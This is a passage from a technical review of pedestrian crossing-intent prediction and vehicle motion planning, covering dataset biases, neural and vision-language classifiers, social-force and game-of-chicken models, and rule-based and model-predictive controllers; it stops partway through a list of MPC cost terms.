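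Researchers use two versions of the JAAD dataset. The full set includes about 2,100 people who are away from the road and do not cross. The behaviour subset excludes them and consists mostly of people who cross or are about to. The choice of version greatly affects scores. The accuracy, precision and recall that Landry and Akhloufi report from their tests imply that about 63% of the people in the behaviour subset crossed. A rule that always predicts a crossing would therefore have an F1 score of about 0.77 on this subset, compared with about 0.3 on the full set.

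### How a video classifier combines its inputs

A classifier usually starts with the box that the detector draws around the pedestrian in each frame. The box's movement across the image shows roughly where the person is going, and its growth shows how quickly the car is approaching. Many networks add the pose, a set of points at the joints and head, from which they can learn posture and orientation. The image itself, or a map that labels each pixel as road, sidewalk or vehicle, shows the surroundings. The car's speed is another common input.

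Some networks process each of these inputs separately and join the results at the end. Others add the inputs one after another, or learn how much weight to give each input and each moment. Using more inputs generally improves the predictions but makes them slower to compute.

TrajFusionNet, the network by Landry and Akhloufi, leaves out pose and works in these steps:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the past boxes and car speeds and predicts both for the next 2 s.
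2. Another transformer looks for signs of a crossing in the combined past and predicted values.
3. In parallel, the software draws the past boxes on the first video frame and the predicted boxes on the last one, and an image network examines both pictures.
4. A final layer combines the two results into a prediction of whether the person will cross.

Removing the predicted path from step 2 lowered the F1 score on PIE from 0.86 to 0.82. Removing it from the pictures lowered the score on the full JAAD set from 0.72 to 0.64.

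In September 2026, Landry and Akhloufi published an extended version, TrajFusionNet+. It adds a graph that links the pedestrian to the road, the sidewalk, and the two other pedestrians and two vehicles that appear largest in the image. It also uses four video frames instead of two. The table compares F1 scores for predictions 1 to 2 s ahead and includes PedFormer (an earlier network by Rasouli and Kotseruba) and a network by Bai and colleagues. Each system was trained and tested on the same dataset.

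| System | PIE | JAAD, full set | JAAD, behaviour subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a crossing | About 0.44 | About 0.3 | About 0.77 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PedFormer (2023) | 0.87 | 0.54 | – |
| TrajFusionNet (2025) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.87 | 0.73 | – |

No system is best on both datasets. TrajFusionNet scores 0.82 on the behaviour subset, only 0.05 more than always predicting a crossing. The 2026 version scores 0.01 higher than its predecessor but takes 197 ms to run instead of 12 ms, mostly because it has to label every pixel in four images. Our car travels 3.1 m in 197 ms. A faster labelling network cuts the time to 88 ms but lowers the score on PIE by 0.01, which cancels the gain there. The older, simpler network is the better choice for a vehicle.

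Working directly from the image also causes errors that a tracker on the ground plane could avoid. In one JAAD clip, the recording car turned at an intersection, which made a person walking along the roadside appear to move sideways across the image, and TrajFusionNet predicted that the person would cross. In a PIE clip, the car stopped at a zebra crossing for other people, and someone standing beside it quickly decided to cross outside the markings. The network had predicted that this person would not cross, because they had barely moved in the half-second it observed.

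### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Vinkestijn and You note that GPT-4V, used without special training, did worse on JAAD than networks built for the task. For their system, GLANCE-LT, they therefore train an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on PIE recordings of people 2 to 4 s before a possible crossing.

The software tiles eight video frames into one picture and marks the pedestrian with a red box in each. The accompanying text gives the car's recent speed and lists seven cues to check, including head direction, waiting at the kerb, the traffic light and other people crossing. The model has to answer yes or no. The software computes a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. It then averages this score with that of TrEP, a smaller network that uses only the box's movement and the car's speed.

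For predictions four seconds ahead on the PIE dataset, the language model alone had an F1 score of 0.55, TrEP alone had 0.62, and the two combined had 0.66. The language model therefore adds some information, but it cannot replace TrEP. Using a language model a quarter of the size changed the combined score by no more than 0.02 for predictions two to four seconds ahead.

Much of that information seems to come from the car's speed. When Vinkestijn and You retrained the language model with speed as the only cue in the text, its F1 score was 0.56 at four seconds and 0.66 at one second, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 with all seven cues. Removing only speed lowered the four-second score from 0.55 to 0.38, and no other single cue mattered nearly as much. TrajFusionNet also depends on speed, but less heavily. Its F1 score on PIE fell from 0.86 to 0.79 when speed was removed.

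Using the car's recorded speed to predict whether a pedestrian will cross is a serious problem for motion planning, because that speed may reflect a human driver's reaction to the pedestrian. An automated car that has not yet reacted gives its classifier no such hint, so the classifier may do worse than its published score when the car most needs a warning. Before using such a classifier, an engineer should test it on recordings from before the driver began to brake, or retrain it without speed and accept the lower score.

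### How the classifiers do on an unfamiliar dataset

A car will drive on streets that are missing from its training data. To address this, Landry and Akhloufi trained one network on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed as an input, and tested it on each. The F1 score of TrajFusionNet+ fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on the full JAAD set. Removing speed alone had lowered the scores to 0.81 and 0.71, so the rest of the fall probably comes from using one set of weights for both datasets. In the same test, an older network by Yang and colleagues predicted a crossing for almost everyone in JAAD, and its accuracy there was 0.20.

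Vinkestijn and You ran a harder test, training only on PIE and testing on JAAD's behaviour subset. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Random guessing would score 0.5. PVIM is another small network, which also uses the pedestrian's pose.

| System | PIE, 1 s | PIE, 4 s | JAAD, 1 s | JAAD, 4 s |
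|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| PVIM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GLANCE-LT, language model only | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

On PIE, the systems do almost as well at four seconds as at one. On JAAD, they are only a little better than chance at one second, and the small networks are at about chance at four. Vinkestijn and You take the language model's 0.63 as a sign that it generalises better. That is possible, but this part of the test had only 59 cases, about 20 of them crossings, so the score has a standard error of about 0.08 and could be due to chance.

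The failure is hard to see from F1 scores alone. The combined system scored 0.67 on JAAD at one second, but half of those cases were crossings, so a rule that always predicts a crossing would score the same. Every system also had an advantage that a car on a new street would not have, because its decision threshold was set using half of the JAAD test data.

A classifier trained on one city is therefore not ready for another, whatever its published score. Local recordings are the most direct remedy. It would also help if the classifier could flag scenes unlike its training data. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* describes a compact transformer that outperformed recent competing models on PSI, another pedestrian dataset, and includes two measures of uncertainty. One, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from typical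 examples, relative to how widely those examples vary. An engineer could run such a measure on recordings from a second city and check whether it rises where the predictions get worse.

### Predicting paths instead of intent

Al-Haideri and Farooq describe several predictors published by driving companies that output paths instead of a yes-or-no answer. MultiPath, from Waymo, starts from a fixed set of typical paths called anchors. The network gives each anchor a probability and then adjusts its shape to the scene. CoverNet, from nuTonomy, chooses among a prepared set of feasible paths. VectorNet, from Waymo and Google, represents lanes, crosswalks and past tracks as short line segments and uses a graph network to learn how they relate.

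These designs have no separate output for crossing intent, which is implicit in the probabilities of the predicted paths. If three of the paths enter the road, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the probability of a crossing is 0.30. The paths also show the planner where and when each crossing would happen. Conventional carmakers and their suppliers have taken a similar approach. In the Bosch study by Herman and colleagues, the planner receives predicted positions, and in the model by Rehder and Kloeden, who worked at BMW, the destination is a hidden variable inside the path prediction.

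The three company networks show how path prediction can replace an intent label, but they date from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of what robotaxis use in 2026.

Al-Haideri and Farooq object that such networks provide no explicit rule for how a pedestrian decides. A separate output for crossing intent partly answers this objection, because an engineer can check that output against labelled crossings. Some networks therefore predict both the path and the crossing intent, using shared layers that feed a separate output for each.

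For motion planning, a path predictor is better as the main model, and a crossing classifier is useful as a check on it. If the classifier assigns an 80% probability to crossing while nearly all the predicted paths stay on the sidewalk, at least one of the two models is wrong, and the planner should treat the prediction as uncertain. The planner can also use the probabilities of different goals directly (see the section on planning while the pedestrian's intent is uncertain).

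### Whether gaze and head direction help

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from knowing where a pedestrian is looking. One argument for using gaze is that people turn their eyes and head before their body when they are about to change direction. Consistent with this, head direction in the PIE recordings separated crossers from non-crossers well before movement did.

Li and colleagues measured how much head and eye direction improve predictions of pedestrian motion in their virtual-reality study of 51 people and automated shuttles. With motion alone, the error of a prediction 2 s ahead was 23.9 cm. Head direction reduced this error by 3.0% and eye direction by 4.0%. Eye direction reduced the error most, by 5.4%, when the shuttle approached at 45° and people had to turn to see it. Li and colleagues expect a larger difference between eyes and head outside the laboratory, because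 a headset narrows the field of view and people wearing one move their eyes less.

These gains are small. A 4% reduction is less than 1 cm, and the advantage of eye direction over head direction was about 2 mm, which was inconclusive after correction for multiple comparisons. Labels for what the person was looking at were even less useful, and knowing whether someone was looking at a shuttle made the predictions slightly worse. The eyes also lead the head by only 20 to 40 ms, during which our car travels at most 0.6 m.

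A stronger objection is that people look at the traffic whether or not they then accept the gap, as the results for the hybrid automaton's gap classifier suggested. Vinkestijn and You cite a finding that more than 90% of pedestrians look at the approaching car before crossing at crosswalks without signals. But in one PIE recording, a person waited at a crosswalk with their head turned to the road and did not cross. All the earlier systems that Vinkestijn and You compared predicted, four seconds ahead, that this person would cross.

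Their experiments seem to support both sides. Including head and gaze as the only cue in the text raised the language model's F1 score at four seconds from 0.31 to 0.50, but the score stayed at 0.55 when they removed it from the full list of seven cues. The other cues may already cover the information in head direction, or the model could still have used the head, which remained visible in the images. A proper test would blur the heads in the images and retrain the model.

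Much of the disagreement about head direction disappears once it is clear what is being predicted and when. Head direction helps most when a person's movement reveals little, for example several seconds before a crossing. It is a better indicator of whether someone wants to cross than of whether they will accept the current gap in traffic, and it adds little once they have started to move. Head direction is worth including where the camera can resolve it, together with the car's distance and speed, so that the model can learn whether a glance means the person will cross or wait. Eye tracking is not worth pursuing for a car at present.

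Treating the absence of a glance as reassuring would be dangerous, because someone who steps out without looking is the pedestrian least likely to notice the car and stop. In the Bayes example, the probability that the person wanted to cross was 0.56 after they slowed down, and it falls to 0.39 if they then do not turn their head. A cautious designer would let a glance raise the predicted probability of crossing intent and leave it unchanged when there is none, although the car would then slow down for some people who were never going to cross.

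## Modelling pedestrians who respond to the vehicle

If a planner predicts what a pedestrian will do before it chooses the car's action, that action can make the prediction wrong. Suppose a car is 47 m from a crosswalk, travelling at 15.6 m/s, and a person is standing at the kerb. The gap is 3 s, so the illustrative gap-acceptance curve gives a 20% probability of crossing. The planner brakes at 3 m/s², which will stop the car about 6 m before the crosswalk. For the first four seconds, the person has little reason to cross, because the car would still arrive within about 2 to 3 s if it stopped braking. After five seconds, the car has almost stopped and would take more than 10 s to arrive at its current speed, so nearly anyone would cross. If the planner still relies on its first prediction and speeds up now, it drives towards a person who is probably crossing because the car braked.

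Camara and colleagues use the term active control for planning that predicts how a pedestrian will respond to the vehicle's future actions and uses that prediction to choose those actions. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and Bellotto, 2020) gives the example of predicting whether a pedestrian will yield if the car accelerates.

### Social forces

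Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe walking as though forces were pushing the pedestrian. The forces stand for motives, such as wanting to get somewhere or to keep away from a stranger. In simplified notation, the pedestrian's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + F(people) + F(borders) + F(attractions) + random variation

Here v is the current velocity, v₀ the desired speed, e the direction of the goal and τ the time the person takes to adjust. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 s, so a standing person initially accelerates at 1.34/0.5 = 2.7 m/s². A wall at distance d pushes back with a force of 50 × e^(−d/0.2) m/s², which is 0.3 m/s² at 1 m and 4.1 m/s² at 0.5 m. Someone walking straight at a wall would come to rest about 0.6 m away, where the two forces balance.

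The original model contains no vehicles. The simplest extension adds a repulsive force from each vehicle, and Helbing and Molnár's rule for moving people shows how that force can depend on speed. In their rule, the force shrinks roughly as e^(−b/σ), where σ sets its range and

b = ½ √((d₁ + d₂)² − s²)

Here, d₁ is the distance from the pedestrian to the other person's current position, d₂ is the distance from the pedestrian to where that person will be in 2 s, and s is the distance that person covers in that time.

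Applied to a car, this rule predicts that braking encourages crossing. For someone 20 m ahead of the car and 2 m to the side of its path, b is 2.1 m when the car drives at 15.6 m/s, about the person's distance from the strip of road the car will cover in the next 2 s. If the car slows to 5 m/s, the strip ends well short of the person and b rises to 14 m. The repulsion almost vanishes, and the person's movement is then driven mainly by the desire to reach the other side.

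An engineer has to fit the strength and range of the vehicle's force to recordings of people near vehicles. With Helbing and Molnár's values for repulsion between people, the force at b = 2.1 m is below 0.01 m/s², so the simulated pedestrian would walk straight in front of the car.

Li and colleagues describe social force models as the most common expert-designed approach to spaces that people and vehicles share. These models work less well at a kerb, because they add forces together, whereas a pedestrian there chooses between crossing and waiting. If the pull of the goal and the push of the car nearly cancel, the simulated pedestrian creeps forward or hovers at the edge of the road. Helbing and Molnár themselves recommend the model for routine situations in which people react automatically, and decision models for complex or new ones. In their simulations, pedestrians formed lanes and took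 turns at a narrow door, although the model included no strategic reasoning.

Some models therefore use forces to simulate movement and a game to simulate decisions. Camara and colleagues describe one by Johora and Müller, in which the pedestrian can continue, slow down or walk around the car, and the car can continue or slow down. One side moves first and the other responds. A developer could add this decision step to the model for the shuttle in a pedestrian street, applying it to people who meet the shuttle head-on and using forces alone for everyone else.

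### A one-step game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. A pedestrian and a car that would reach the same spot at the same time face a similar choice. In the simplest version, both decide once, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. Yielding carries a penalty of 1 for the delay, and a crash carries a penalty of 100 for each side. The table gives the pedestrian's penalty first and the car's second.

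| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | 100, 100 |

If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian loses 1 by yielding and 100q on average by going, so the two choices are equally good when q = 0.01. By the same calculation, the car's two choices are equally good when the pedestrian goes with probability 0.01. If both go with this probability, they are in a mixed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose at random. A crash then happens in 0.01 × 0.01 of encounters, or one in 10,000.

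A pedestrian facing a car that always yields will always go, because going then carries no penalty, while yielding still carries a penalty of 1. A person needs about 4.5 s to cross a two-lane road, so the car never moves if someone new steps out at least once in that time. This is another form of the freezing robot problem, caused here by pedestrians who have learned to take priority.

The mixed equilibrium does not reduce the car's loss in a single encounter, since going and yielding both give it an average loss of 1. The car would do better only if pedestrians believed that it goes more than 1% of the time, because they would then always yield. The one-step game also leaves most encounters unresolved, because both sides yield in 98% of them and the model does not predict who moves next.

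The result changes if one side moves first. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a jaywalker who decides whether to step out before the car responds. They solve the game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision. Once the pedestrian is on the road, the car can brake at a cost of 1 or crash at a cost of 100, using the costs in the table, so it brakes. The pedestrian can predict this and steps out. In this version, a threat to keep driving is not credible, whether a human or a computer is driving, provided the car can still stop and the pedestrian trusts it to do so.

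### Sequential chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a series of small games called sequential chicken. The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two squares (fast). They crash if both are in the last two squares of their paths at the same time. Apart from avoiding a crash, each wants to get through as soon as possible.

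The solution works backwards from the crossing point. Let v(y, x) be the value of the game, to each side, when the car is y squares and the pedestrian x squares away. The four combinations of slow and fast lead to four possible next positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Once a program has these four values, it can treat them as the payoffs of a one-step game, find the game's equilibrium and store the result as v(y, x). It then moves on to positions further out. Some positions have several equilibria, so Fox and colleagues also developed a rule for selecting one. A car can compute the whole table before it drives and look up its action on the road.

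As long as the two sides are equally far away, each slows down with a probability that rises towards one half as they approach. If only one slows, the tie is broken, and from then on both move fast and the side that did not slow passes first. For example, if each side slows with a probability of 0.3, exactly one of them slows in 42% of turns, and the tie has a 7% chance of lasting five turns. The probability of a crash becomes small but never reaches zero, which Fox and colleagues show is unavoidable if the two sides can signal only through their positions.

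The model leaves out steering, gestures and lights. It also leaves out complete stops, so that every game ends. This is a serious omission at a crosswalk, where stopping is the usual way to yield.

### How much people will pay to avoid a crash

Sequential chicken has one behavioural parameter, which Camara and colleagues call θ. It is the ratio of the value of avoiding a collision to the value of saving time. If time is in seconds, a θ of 100 means that a crash is as bad as a 100 s delay.

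In the first experiment, reported in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), eight pairs of people played a board game in which they moved pieces towards an intersection, secretly choosing one or two squares each turn. The value of a crash that best fit their choices was about zero. In some games, the winner received two chocolates and the other player one, but both got nothing if they collided. These games had more collisions than the others. Players apparently cared about winning, so the experiment shows how to estimate the value of a crash but does not give a usable estimate.

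*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews the experiments that followed. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, 89% of their actions matched the model's optimal play, but the fitted penalty for a crash was equivalent to only about 3 s of time. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, participants cared much more about avoiding a crash, and the review describes the fitted penalty as worth almost infinite time. However, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Merat, Camara and colleagues) reports a virtual-reality study in which people valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 s. Taken literally, that is 0.16 s, so the size of the virtual-reality estimate is unclear.

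*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of a one-person automated vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. Participants had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. Every half-second, the vehicle checked whether it and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If so, it played the game, assuming that a crash was as bad as a 100 s delay, and either kept its speed or halved it. The vehicle's obstacle detection ignored pedestrians, so a passenger held a switch that stopped the vehicle when released.

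The pedestrian and vehicle were on course for a conflict at 572 recorded moments. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these cases and slowed immediately in 26%. The probability that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from near zero at 4 m from the meeting point to almost one close to it, as the model predicts. In the last metre, almost all pedestrians yielded, whereas the model predicts that they yield about half the time on each turn. The best-fitting crash cost was again 3 s.

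That value cannot be realistic for a street. In the one-step game, with a yielding cost of 1 and a crash cost of 3, each side would go a third of the time and one encounter in nine would end in a crash. Participants knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone could stop it. Three forced emergency stops, and said afterwards that they were testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The fitted cost may also include the discomfort of a near miss, because the model counts being in the same square as a crash. Soni and Fox did not fit a competing model to the data, so the results do not show that people reason strategically. A pedestrian who simply becomes more cautious as the vehicle gets closer could produce a similar curve.

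It is also unclear how the model should treat a pedestrian who has more to lose than the car. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side yields more often. According to Soni and Fox, the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same and the car yields less. The mixed equilibrium of the one-step game differs from both. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash is 10,000 instead of 100, the car goes only once in 10,000 encounters, because a much smaller risk is enough to make the pedestrian indifferent between going and yielding. An engineer who uses unequal losses should check the resulting behaviour, since neither intuition nor the published summaries reliably predict it.

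### Whether a car should make threats

A car that follows the equilibrium strategy must sometimes drive on when it could have yielded, and very occasionally hit a pedestrian. Camara and Fox call this unethical and warn that the law might treat such a collision as premeditated. They suggest replacing the threat of a crash with a smaller but more frequent penalty, such as driving uncomfortably close to the pedestrian.

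A car can safely put pressure on a pedestrian only at distances where the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way by themselves. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone. For example, a person walking at 1.5 m/s needs 1.3 s to cross the path of a shuttle 2 m wide. If the shuttle is moving at 3 m/s, the person depends on it to brake once it is within 4 m. With a delay of half a second and hard braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle can stop in 2.4 m, so the trust zone is 1.6 m long, from 2.4 m to 4 m ahead of the shuttle.

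Our car at 15.6 m/s has no trust zone, because it can no longer stop once it is within 32 m of the pedestrian, who can still get clear unaided until it is 21 m away. By the time the car is close enough to put any pressure on the pedestrian, a collision may be unavoidable. Intimidation is therefore not a reasonable option for a car at this speed, and even for a shuttle the margin is small. A planner can use sequential chicken to predict what pedestrians will do without carrying out the threats in the model.

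### Do pedestrians exploit cautious vehicles?

Adam Millard-Ball predicted in 2016 that pedestrians would be able to step out in front of automated vehicles with impunity. In his Planetizen summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he points out that on most streets pedestrians let cars pass even when pedestrians have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or not paying attention. In the one-step game, a pedestrian should wait if more than 1% of drivers fail to yield. If automated cars fail to yield only once in 10,000 encounters, the pedestrian should always go, provided the car has enough distance to brake. Millard-Ball expects this to slow automated vehicles down in cities and perhaps make cities more pleasant for walking.

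The clearest support comes from automated minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Camara, Romano and colleagues report that once local people learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them, some pedestrians for fun. The hidden-driver experiment and the reports of bolder crossing described earlier are consistent with this, though most of that evidence comes from single encounters or simulators.

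Other studies find that pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles. Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2020) found that most participants in their virtual-reality experiments did not expect the automated car to stop. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* examines near-collisions from Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving recordings from six US cities, and reports that pedestrians reacted faster to the automated vehicle making the recordings than to ordinary cars. A model trained on these encounters also predicts that pedestrians cross more slowly in front of the automated vehicle and yield to it more often.

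This is weak evidence against exploitation. The higher yielding rate comes from encounters the model generated, so it depends on how well the model generalises. People may have recognised the recording vehicle by its sensors, but they had little chance to learn how it behaved. Because the data were selected for near-collisions, they may also leave out people who step out when the car has plenty of room to stop.

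Experience probably explains much of the disagreement. People on the minibus routes met the same vehicles for weeks, and shuttles usually drive slowly enough to stop easily, which satisfies Millard-Ball's condition. Someone who meets an unfamiliar automated car at 15.6 m/s has good reason to be careful. Pedestrians are therefore likely to become bolder over time, especially around slow vehicles on fixed routes, and a prediction model fitted during the first weeks of a service may later underestimate how many people cross. Operators could detect this change by recording how often people step out at each gap and refitting the model every few months.

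### Pedestrians who do their best within human limits

Game models usually assume that both sides know each other's position and calculate perfectly. Computational rationality instead assumes that people choose the best behaviour they can within the limits of their senses, minds and bodies. The September 2026 model by Wang and colleagues takes this approach, replacing the hybrid automaton's single decision per gap with a new choice every 0.3 s.

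The simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away, and estimates their motion from noisy distances. It walks at 1.2 m/s, runs at 3 m/s and steps back at 2 m/s, and each change of action takes effect after a short motor delay.

Training rewards the pedestrian as follows:

- reaching the other side: +40, plus up to 5 for progress on the way
- being hit: −120
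- coming within 3 m of a vehicle: −3
- each second that passes: −0.2
- running: −0.5
- stepping back: −0.1

With these numbers, a collision is as bad as 600 s of delay, compared with 3 s in the experiment by Soni and Fox. Even so, the pedestrian is reckless by human standards. Someone who would otherwise never get across gains by trying to cross as long as the risk of being hit is below about 25%, since 0.75 × 40 equals 0.25 × 120. This may help explain why vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian so often.

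Wang and colleagues tested the trained pedestrian on ten behaviours that earlier studies of real pedestrians had documented. The table's odds figures show how much the odds of a behaviour rose with each step from light to medium to dense traffic.

| Documented behaviour | Result in the simulation | Closeness to human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitating before crossing, more often in dense traffic | Odds × 11.7 | Same direction |
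| Accepting a shorter gap after a long wait | More pedestrians accepted a repeated gap as time passed | Weak test |
| Crossing more often when the vehicle will take longer to arrive | Reproduced | Same pattern as human data, different timing |
| Crossing more often in front of a faster vehicle with the same arrival time | Reproduced | Same pattern as human data |
| Crossing earlier when a yielding vehicle approaches slowly | Reproduced | Same order as human data, different times |
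| Crossing earlier when a yielding vehicle stops further away | Reproduced | Same order as human data, different times |
| Abandoning a crossing, more often in dense traffic | Odds × 2.8 | Same direction |
| Running or stepping back from danger | Odds × 2.3 for stepping back, × 1.1 for running | Same direction, weak for running |
| Crossing in one go in light traffic | Less common as traffic increased | Same direction |
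| Crossing in stages in dense traffic | Odds × 2.3 | Same direction |

The model's pedestrians therefore cross earlier when the vehicle brakes earlier, which is the response that matters most to a planner. The model learned this even though the simulated vehicles never yielded to pedestrians during training and slowed only for traffic lights, congestion or other vehicles.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Crossing in one go and crossing in stages are opposites by definition, so the last two rows report the same finding. The test of impatience measured the share of pedestrians who had accepted a repeated gap by a given time, which rises even if nobody becomes less patient. With a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap, 65% of pedestrians will have accepted one by the tenth. Any real impatience might come from the simulation's time limit. Each trial ended after 60 s and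 the simulated pedestrian could perceive the elapsed time, so it had a reason to take more risks towards the end.

The traffic measure has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues classified each trial's traffic density by the number of vehicles that passed near the crosswalk before the trial ended. A pedestrian who hesitates stays longer, so more vehicles pass and the trial counts as denser. Part of the link between dense traffic and hesitation may therefore arise because hesitation raises the measured density. Counting vehicles per minute would avoid this.

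On a new map, without further training, the trained pedestrian still crossed successfully in about 82% of trials, but its collision rate rose from 7.5% to 9.5%. Further training on that map raised the success rate to 86.3% and lowered the collision rate to 8.2%. In another test, Wang and colleagues continued training in lighter, slower traffic whose drivers yielded more often. The pedestrian then hesitated less, abandoned fewer crossings and walked more steadily. This suggests that a developer could use the model to study how pedestrians might exploit a cautious planner, by letting the simulated pedestrian learn from repeated encounters with it.

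The model covers only single pedestrians at crosswalks. It omits traffic lights, where people look, and vehicles hidden behind others, and its designers chose the rewards rather than measuring what people value. Wang and colleagues also did not remove the noise, the motor delay or individual rewards one at a time, so it is unclear which of them produces which behaviour. A developer who changes one to represent, say, an older pedestrian therefore cannot assume that the other behaviours will stay realistic.

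## Using predicted paths as constraints on the vehicle's motion

A planner has to turn a prediction of a pedestrian's movements into a speed for the car. Simple controllers set the speed with a few fixed rules and need almost no prediction. More complex controllers treat the predicted path as a region the car must stay out of, and search for the best motion that satisfies this constraint.

### Rules that react when the pedestrian moves

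Rule-based crosswalk controllers are usually state machines, programs that switch between a few fixed behaviours. Jayaraman and colleagues built one with four states (maintain speed, yield, hard stop and accelerate) as a baseline for their own planner. Its only input about the pedestrian is whether they are crossing the car's lane. When someone starts to cross, the car always brakes at v²/(2d), the deceleration needed to stop from speed v within the remaining distance d. It speeds up again once the person has left the lane.

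*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-mode controller that also uses the pedestrian's position and walking speed, so the car does not have to stop for everyone. The car drives at the speed limit until someone starts moving towards the crosswalk. The controller calculates how long the person needs to reach the car's path and subtracts the time the car needs to reach a stopping point 5 m before the crosswalk. If the difference is more than 4 s, the car drives on. Otherwise, what the car does depends on its distance to the stopping point. The last column applies these rules to our car at 15.6 m/s.

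| Mode | When the controller selects it | Distance to the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | The car has a time advantage of more than 4 s | Depends on the pedestrian |
| Yield | The car can stop at 2 m/s² | More than 61 m |
| Hard braking | The car can stop, but only at 2 to 9 m/s² | 14 to 61 m |
| Speed up | The car cannot stop even at 9 m/s² | Less than 14 m |

Only the first row depends on exactly where the pedestrian is and how fast they walk. For the other three, the controller only needs to detect that the person has started to move and apply the local law, which determines when they have left the relevant part of the crosswalk. Kapania and colleagues use the whole crosswalk for California, but only the car's half for Louisiana.

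In 750 simulated crossings with a speed limit of 4.5 m/s, the car stayed at least 2 m away from the pedestrian. Kapania and colleagues then ran six trials with a real car at up to 7 m/s and a virtual pedestrian. In the hardest braking trial, the pedestrian stepped out 2.5 s ahead of the car. The car braked at 5 m/s², but its brakes responded late and it stopped almost 2.5 m past its intended stopping point, still about 2.5 m short of the crosswalk.

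These results do not apply at higher speeds. A gentle stop takes 5 m at 4.5 m/s, but 61 m at our car's higher speed. Our car would therefore have to brake hard for anyone who accepts a gap of less than 4.2 s, as many people do. The real car would also travel 7.8 m during its half-second brake delay, which is more than the 5 m margin.

The speed-up rule is also unsafe as written. Suppose our car is 10 m from the stopping point and 15 m from the crosswalk when someone steps out. Full braking would stop it 1.5 m before the crosswalk, but the rule makes it accelerate because it can no longer stop at the stopping point. The decision to accelerate should instead depend on whether the car can stop before the crosswalk. The printed speed-control formula also has the wrong sign, so it would make a car below the speed limit slow down further.

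Newer state machines can also steer. The controller in *Control of Automated Vehicles in Vehicle-Pedestrian Environment* by Saim, Al-Shareeda and colleagues (2024) can swerve left or right within the lane. It requires information on which part of the lane the pedestrian is in and whether they are walking on, waiting or turning back. Its decision tables mark the situations in which a collision is unavoidable, so that the car can act before it enters one of them.

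Swerving is risky because the pedestrian may turn back and walk into the car's new path. Saim and colleagues rate both slowing and stopping as low-risk for three of four pedestrian actions, but each swerve as low-risk for only two. Their braking thresholds need to be recalculated before use, because they give stopping distances of 4.3 m and 3.3 m for a vehicle braking from 8 m/s at 1 and 2 m/s², when the correct distances are 32 m and 16 m.

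### Planning around a predicted path

If the car can predict a crossing before it starts, it can slow down earlier and more gently. Suppose the car is 62 m from the crosswalk and a pedestrian will clear its lane in 5 s. At constant speed, the car would arrive after 4 s. If it brakes at 1.3 m/s², it arrives just after the pedestrian has cleared the lane and doesn't have to stop. If it starts braking one second later, it has to brake at 2 m/s² to arrive at the same moment.

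Model predictive control (MPC) finds such a plan by optimising the next few seconds of motion under constraints. The car carries out the first step of the plan, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Jayaraman and colleagues combined MPC with the hybrid automaton described earlier, which predicts the pedestrian's path from position and speed alone.

Their vehicle model covers only motion along the lane. In each time step Δt, the position x and speed v change according to

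x(next) = x + vΔt and v(next) = v + aΔt

where a is the acceleration that the planner chooses. The planner looks 5 s ahead and minimises the sum of four costs:

- **Progress:** the squared distance between the car's position at the end of the 5 s and a target beyond the crosswalk
- **Speed:** the squared difference from the speed limit, 16 m/s in the simulation
- **Acceleration:** the squared acceleration, which discourages unnecessary braking and speeding up
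- **Jerk:** the squared change in acceleration from one step to the next, which makes the ride smoother

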